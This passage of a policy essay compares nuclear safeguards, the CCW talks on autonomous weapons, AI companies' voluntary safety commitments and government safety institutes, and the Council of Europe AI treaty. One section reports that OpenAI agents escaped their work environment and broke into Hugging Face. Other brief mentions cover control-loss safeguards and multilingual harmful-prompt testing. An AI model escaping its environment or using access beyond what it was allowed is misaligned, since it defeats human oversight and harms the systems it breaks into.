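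The IAEA helped most with a dispute over who should do the inspecting. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties in August 1967, they left the article on safeguards blank. Western European governments wanted Euratom to go on inspecting its own members. The Soviet Union did not want West Germany to be inspected only by its allies. The IAEA was an obvious compromise because both superpowers already sat on its board. In 1973 it agreed to share the work with Euratom. The agency also gave the negotiators tested procedures, though Euratom and American inspectors could have supplied much of the same experience.

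Without the IAEA, governments would have had to create an inspectorate after 1968. The agency's first inspection came more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech, but much of that delay came from Cold War disputes that had since eased. The chemical weapons inspectorate began work in 1997, four years after its treaty opened for signature. The IAEA's early start therefore probably saved the nuclear regime several years, but the treaty could have existed without it.

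### What this route cost

The agency was part of a wider policy that spread nuclear knowledge before anyone could reliably check how countries used it. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but there were no international inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

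Researchers disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Miller argues that such programmes make secret work easier to notice and sanctions more damaging. The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance, including training and research reactors, while Miller studied power programmes. Help with research, which came first, looks like the riskier part of Atoms for Peace.

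The concessions that brought in West Germany and Japan left the gap that Iraq later used. Governments had known since 1971 that routine inspections would cover only declared plants, but they approved the Additional Protocol only after Iraq's programme came to light. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, notes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when things went well and gave it more to do after setbacks such as the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents. The agency's staff had technical knowledge throughout, but governments were slow to let them use it.

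### The treaty in 2026

The Additional Protocol is still voluntary. In June 2025 it was in force for 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, but not for the other 47, which included Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. Guinea and Somalia have since brought both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol into force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

With the protocol, the agency can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, not just the material the country has declared. According to the EU statement, it has reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both agreements. States with very little nuclear material have also been able to opt out of most checks. The IAEA tightened the terms of this exemption in 2005, but reported that in 2024 it could draw no conclusion for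 15 states still using the old terms.

Iran is the most serious problem. It stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021. In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had not credibly explained signs of undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations. The agency judged that these locations had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). In June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later.

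A year later, inspectors still had no access to the damaged sites. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to a letter quoted by the IAEA (2026). In November, Iran said talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The European Union maintains that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances.

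Other governments may conclude from the attacks that accepting inspections offers little protection. But Iran had failed for years to answer the agency's questions, so its experience is a poor guide to how rivals would treat a state that cooperated fully.

The dispute was also one reason the treaty's review conference failed in New York in May 2026. The draft final document said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the text for adoption.

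The 11th review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United States had blocked the 2015 document over plans for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime. However, the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, and neither their obligations nor the inspections depend on a final document. An agreed text would not have given inspectors access to Iran's uranium. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them.

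## Autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Consensus matters more in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) than at nuclear review conferences, because the CCW's parties use their conferences to write new rules, which a single objection can block. Since 2014 they have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 they agreed to continue drafting until 2028, but did not decide whether the result will be binding.

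### A treaty made of protocols

Governments adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The main text contains only general and procedural articles. The rules on weapons are in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them when it joins, much as Mediterranean states had to accept protocols along with the Barcelona Convention. The first three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on unexploded munitions in 2003. They have added none since (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

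The earlier example of 31 states, whose preferred pollution cuts run from 31 per cent down to 1, shows how much a consensus rule can weaken a treaty. A state that wants a cut of *x* prefers any cut below 2*x* to no treaty at all. If every state must agree, the cut has to stay below 2 per cent. If 21 votes are enough, it can be anything below 22 per cent, because the 21st most ambitious state wants 11.

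However, a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a state does not need a veto to avoid unwanted duties. The veto lets it stop other states from making rules among themselves in that forum. Governments may want this power because a treaty can stigmatize a weapon, which makes it harder to sell or to use alongside allies, even for countries that never joined.

### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

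By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. The United States resisted until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind. The convention's parties adopted a ban the next month, before any army had used such weapons widely. The ban had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. But it required little of them, since it covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

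The convention did help the laser ban. In 1993, France had asked for a review conference to deal with mines, and supporters of the laser ban could use the same meeting.

Mines proved much harder. In May 1996 the parties agreed that anti-personnel mines must be detectable and, outside fenced and guarded areas, must destroy or disable themselves. States could take nine more years to meet these requirements, and armies could keep laying mines. Many governments wanted a complete ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to sign one in Ottawa by the end of 1997. They negotiated it under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States stayed out after failing to get an exception for Korea, and Russia and China also stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

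Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which do not explode on landing and later kill civilians. In November 2006 the CCW parties could not agree to negotiate a protocol on them, so Norway began separate talks in February 2007. The United States had opposed negotiations in the CCW but supported them from that June. In May 2008, 107 states in the Norwegian-led talks adopted a ban in Dublin.

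The CCW talks continued, and by 2011 the parties had a draft protocol that would ban cluster munitions made before 1980 and allow many newer ones. The United States said it would have to give up more than two million of its own. About fifty states objected, mostly ones that had signed the stronger 2008 treaty, because they thought the protocol would make the remaining weapons look legitimate. The CCW decides by consensus, which this time helped the states that wanted stricter law, and the talks collapsed that November. The draft might have removed some old weapons from states that were never going to join the 2008 treaty, though many of these weapons were near the end of their useful lives anyway.

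### From expert meetings to a draft text

The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend. It first met in November 2017, after the UN cancelled an earlier session because some states had not paid their contributions.

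In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not prohibit anything that the laws of war had previously allowed. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States cited them as part of a "significant body of work".

Many governments wanted more, and in 2023 fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct in December 2021 (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). In 2023 it told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding agreement.

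In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". As chair, the Netherlands developed a draft over several sessions. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them. Reaching Critical Will noted that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

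Supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on states' views. In 2025 a draft Assembly resolution asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the parties to "advance to negotiations", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution but opposed this one, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. Support for a treaty is weaker than the 163 votes suggest, because the resolution asked for "an instrument" without saying that it should be binding.

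### What the experts agreed on

In early September 2026 diplomats doubted that the group would adopt its text, because the United States and Russia objected to it (Le Poidevin). The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, but only after the two countries had weakened it. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents, describes the report's contents.

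The report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. A drone that patrols an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank would therefore count, but a missile that steers itself towards a tank an officer has picked would not.

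States should keep such weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles of the laws of war without agreeing on any prohibitions. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was not included in the final text.

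### The November 2026 review conference

Governments came to the conference in Geneva with very different plans for the next round of talks:

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
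| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Its foreign ministry called restrictions "premature". The European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

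The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries backed binding rules. This number usually comes from a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states, which Jurist describes more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding agreement.

On the first day Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave way on the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan to negotiate a protocol. By Friday night the text instead proposed an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past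 three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

The group will now draft an instrument by consensus and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", but said people could see it as half full or half empty (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

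### Whether twelve years of talks helped

States now agree much more closely on what an autonomous weapon is and how armies should control one. The United States and Russia joined the consensus on a text that limits targets, time and area, though it only recommends these measures. The group's task has also moved from discussing the subject to listing elements, and now to drafting an instrument.

The talks have made little progress on whether the rules should be binding. The United States wanted a non-binding code in 2021 and a non-binding document in 2026, and its votes in the General Assembly became more hostile in between. More countries asked for a treaty, but this did not persuade the states that could block one. Even the agreed measures may be the kind of shallow promise that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, if they require armies to do only what those armies already intended.

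It is harder to say whether the talks delayed a treaty. The Ottawa ban took fourteen months from Axworthy's invitation to signature, and the cluster munitions ban took fifteen from Norway's first meeting to an agreed text. A group of states could have tried the same with autonomous weapons, but none has completed such a treaty. The CCW talks probably contributed by giving supporters a reason to wait. In June 2026, ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) still urged states to use the review conference to launch negotiations for a new protocol.

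But a separate attempt in, say, 2018 would have been difficult too. Autonomous weapons had few known victims and no agreed definition, whereas campaigners against mines could point to thousands of victims and a weapon everyone could recognise. Activists quoted by the Associated Press now say armies have used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, but each year of talks makes it harder to do the same for autonomous weapons.

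### Whether to leave the consensus forum

Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now negotiate outside the Convention, since either Russia or the United States can veto binding rules again in 2028. The General Assembly is one route. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A separate treaty can also achieve a good deal without the major powers. Parties to the Ottawa landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and many countries outside it have stopped exporting mines.

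The main argument for staying is that a treaty without the leading military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. 日本時事新聞 makes this case for Japan, whose neighbours Russia, China and North Korea would probably stay out. The Ottawa landmine ban shows how the absence of such powers can weaken a treaty later. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of using mines against an invasion. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had similar doubts about starting security treaties with a small group.

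Governments can use both forums for now. They did so on cluster munitions for more than four years, and the American change of position in June 2007 suggests that outside talks can make a reluctant power more willing to negotiate in the CCW. Supporters could start separate talks now and still attend the expert group, whose next session opens on 1 March 2027. They would risk repeating 2011, when states with a strong treaty of their own blocked a weaker one that might have bound the major powers.

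Violations of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to detect than violations of the mine ban. The treaty would influence states that did not join mainly by making the weapons disreputable, which requires people to know when an army has used one. Investigators can identify a mine from its fragments, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target. An army could also turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one by changing its software.

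## AI companies' voluntary commitments and government safety institutes

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule. For general-purpose AI, they began by asking companies for voluntary commitments. Since 2023, most leading developers have promised to test their models for severe risks, and several governments have set up institutes to run their own tests. Within about two and a half years, parts of these commitments had become law in the European Union, California and New York.

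### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did.

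Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They applied these to all 16 companies, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the group then settled the rest. OpenAI met 25 criteria, or 83 per cent, and Apple met four, or 13 per cent. The average was about 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero in that area.

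A score of zero may mean only that a company published nothing about a commitment, since just one of the eight required public reporting. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either.

The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, the same selection problem that complicates the acid rain studies. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The scores therefore show how much companies disclosed rather than how much they changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly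 to show what they did differently because of it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked companies to publish their safety policies beforehand, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Four major developers also agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's new safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

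The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more precise set of promises. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies promised to:

1. assess a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close each model is to them;
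3. explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will secure unreleased model weights;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. assign responsibility and resources for it within the company;
7. publish how they are keeping these promises, unless that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information;
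8. explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks and the company's compliance.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain any later changes to its approach. The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices", which covers the same subjects as the eight White House commitments, in the same order.

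The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish frameworks. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter article Wildeford wrote at the Paris summit, lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that did so around that time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed in Seoul, so the promise mattered most for companies further behind. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework in 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

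Governments did less to meet their own commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that they agreed in Seoul to develop proposals on shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. Csernatoni (2024) had warned four months earlier, in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, that the French hosts were playing down safety in favour of economic growth.

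The New Delhi summit of 2026 produced another declaration, and governments have announced hosts up to 2028. But the series still has only an ad hoc secretariat, and each host sets its own agenda, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). A new host can therefore change the summit's focus, which is harder to do at a treaty's conference of the parties.

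### What the safety frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision from any framework on every criterion would score 51, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting provisions that a competitor has already published.

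The companies did best on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where nine of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify, although they had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent.

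These scores measure how far the documents fall short of a mature industry's standards, and say nothing about how often companies break their promises. They also can't be compared with the White House scores, which use an easier standard. (Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which came third.)

Some companies later weakened their frameworks:

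| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Have outsiders test its safeguards | "May" show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2 and 3 | Treat AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, as a threshold | Same threshold, with no figure |
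| Google DeepMind, versions 2 and 3 | Name three internal councils that oversee the framework | Refer to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause on its own if its safeguards are inadequate | Promise removed |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, while Anthropic explained its decision at length. Anthropic therefore kept the Seoul promise to give reasons, but its new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual report on test results, although it had promised to share them.

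Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. This protects the company from losing business to less careful competitors, but one company's relaxation can then justify another's. Under the Paris climate agreement, by contrast, each country's new pledge should go further than its last.

### What safety institutes do

A safety institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and develops better ways of testing. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. Like the early IAEA, they started with no agreed rules to verify. Both needed companies' consent to access unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. Of the 16 companies, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with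 sharing non-public information with the government.

In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). An international network of AI safety institutes grew out of the statement and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not joined the Seoul statement, and Germany and Italy, which had, were not founding members.

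The main bodies soon dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security. In June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both countries' institutes survived a change of government, though the American one might not have if it had still been called a safety institute. Its mandate could now lead it to oppose binding international rules.

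In a joint exercise led by Singapore, institutes from nine of the network's members tested two models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, for example about violent crime or private data, and compared human reviewers' judgements of the answers with those of an AI grader. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and type of harm. A model that passes a test in English may therefore be unsafe in another language.

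The exercise also gave the institutes practice in running the same test in different countries, which any future inspection system would need. However, both models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them, so the institutes got no practice in asking a company for access or handling its secrets, which are the harder parts of testing an unreleased model.

### From promises to law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this, and signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, whose main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

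| Seoul promise, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and comply with it |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Secure "unreleased model weights" | Protect the model against theft | Describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" |
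| Give reasons for changes | Record how and why the framework changed | Publish each major change and a justification within 30 days |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay too high | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No equivalent |

The phrase "unreleased model weights" passed from the White House commitments to the Seoul text and then into California law. Europe retained the promise to stop, but California only requires a company to describe how it decides whether to stop.

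The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, barring developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to drop this ban and bring the text close to California's. The act's start date is January 2027. Both states also require companies to report serious safety incidents to the state, a duty companies had not accepted at Seoul. California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours.

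California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate "compliance framework" alongside its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. If other companies do the same, their enforceable frameworks will contain the minimum, and their stronger promises will remain voluntary.

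The voluntary commitments did little to bring about these laws. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. But much of the laws' content came from the commitments. Once twelve companies had published frameworks, none could easily claim that writing one was impractical. The voluntary chemicals procedure contributed to the later chemicals treaty in a similar way.

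### Outside assessors and proposed limits

In August 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

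AI companies began to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to embed evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. On 15 October Anthropic gave such access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

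This is real progress on the promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings, for which Stelling and colleagues had given all twelve companies a score of zero. Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation and, unlike bank examiners, don't work for a regulator that can penalise the company.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed going beyond observation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*₁ in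 the first case, *p*₂ in the second and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model assigns the correct word a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three cases. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies might agree, for example, not to train a model to a perplexity below 3.5 until they can reliably detect when it deceives them.

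Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, admitting that they would show competitors where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this and called perplexity a good candidate for a measure of intelligence. Because publication revealed useful information to competitors, it is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a promise that required no sacrifice would be.

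Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. A company at the limit could therefore make its models more capable through extra reinforcement learning without lowering their perplexity.

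European states had a joint programme to monitor acid rain, but only an AI company or the assessors it admits can measure an unreleased model. The proposal also sets no permanent ceiling, because the limits would rise as safeguards improve. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a comment on OpenAI's article, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced immediate steps on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are small, but they slow Anthropic relative to its competitors and don't require anyone else's agreement.

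### Whether promises prepare the way for rules or replace them

Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments are a normal stage in regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before governments wrote them into law, and trying out a rule voluntarily shows whether it works. Commitments can also have legal effects before any new law exists, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* similarly said that the commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

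Wildeford also sees limits to this path. Companies can withdraw a promise whenever they like, and competition pushes them to do so. Aviation had decades to learn from its accidents, while AI is changing much faster and a single failure could be catastrophic. AI law has so far moved quickly compared with other regimes. California's rules took effect two and a half years after the White House commitments, while the chemicals procedure took almost fifteen years to enter into force as a treaty. This comparison is limited, because California could act alone and a treaty needs many governments.

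Critics think the promises may delay binding rules. Csernatoni describes the summits as a kind of spectacle that can hide the lack of enforceable rules. Companies' political spending supports the suspicion that they prefer promises to laws. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas, such as auditing and incident reporting, but pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement with Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Brockman, who co-wrote the November proposal for limits, has been one of its main funders. The committee has also campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

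New York offers the best evidence that voluntary commitments may displace stricter rules. Legislators there passed a ban on deploying dangerous models, then replaced it with a law much closer to what companies had already volunteered to do. Companies' existing frameworks made that compromise easy to draft. But the industry also lobbied hard against the original bill, and might well have defeated the ban even if no company had published a framework.

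## Governments' agreements on AI so far

Governments have promised each other much less on AI than the European Union, California and New York now require of companies. They have concluded one binding treaty, which was still not in force in late October 2026. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a series of meetings, neither of which can make rules. China is building its own organisation without Western members, and the United States rejects global governance of AI.

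### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), people must be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system, get information about systems that significantly affect their rights, and challenge the resulting decisions. Governments must also keep assessing the risks and consider whether some uses need a ban.

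According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, a government may be able to meet these duties with laws it already has, and the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights.

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) applies fully only to public authorities and companies working for them. For other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary, so a government could cite promises like those companies made to the White House.

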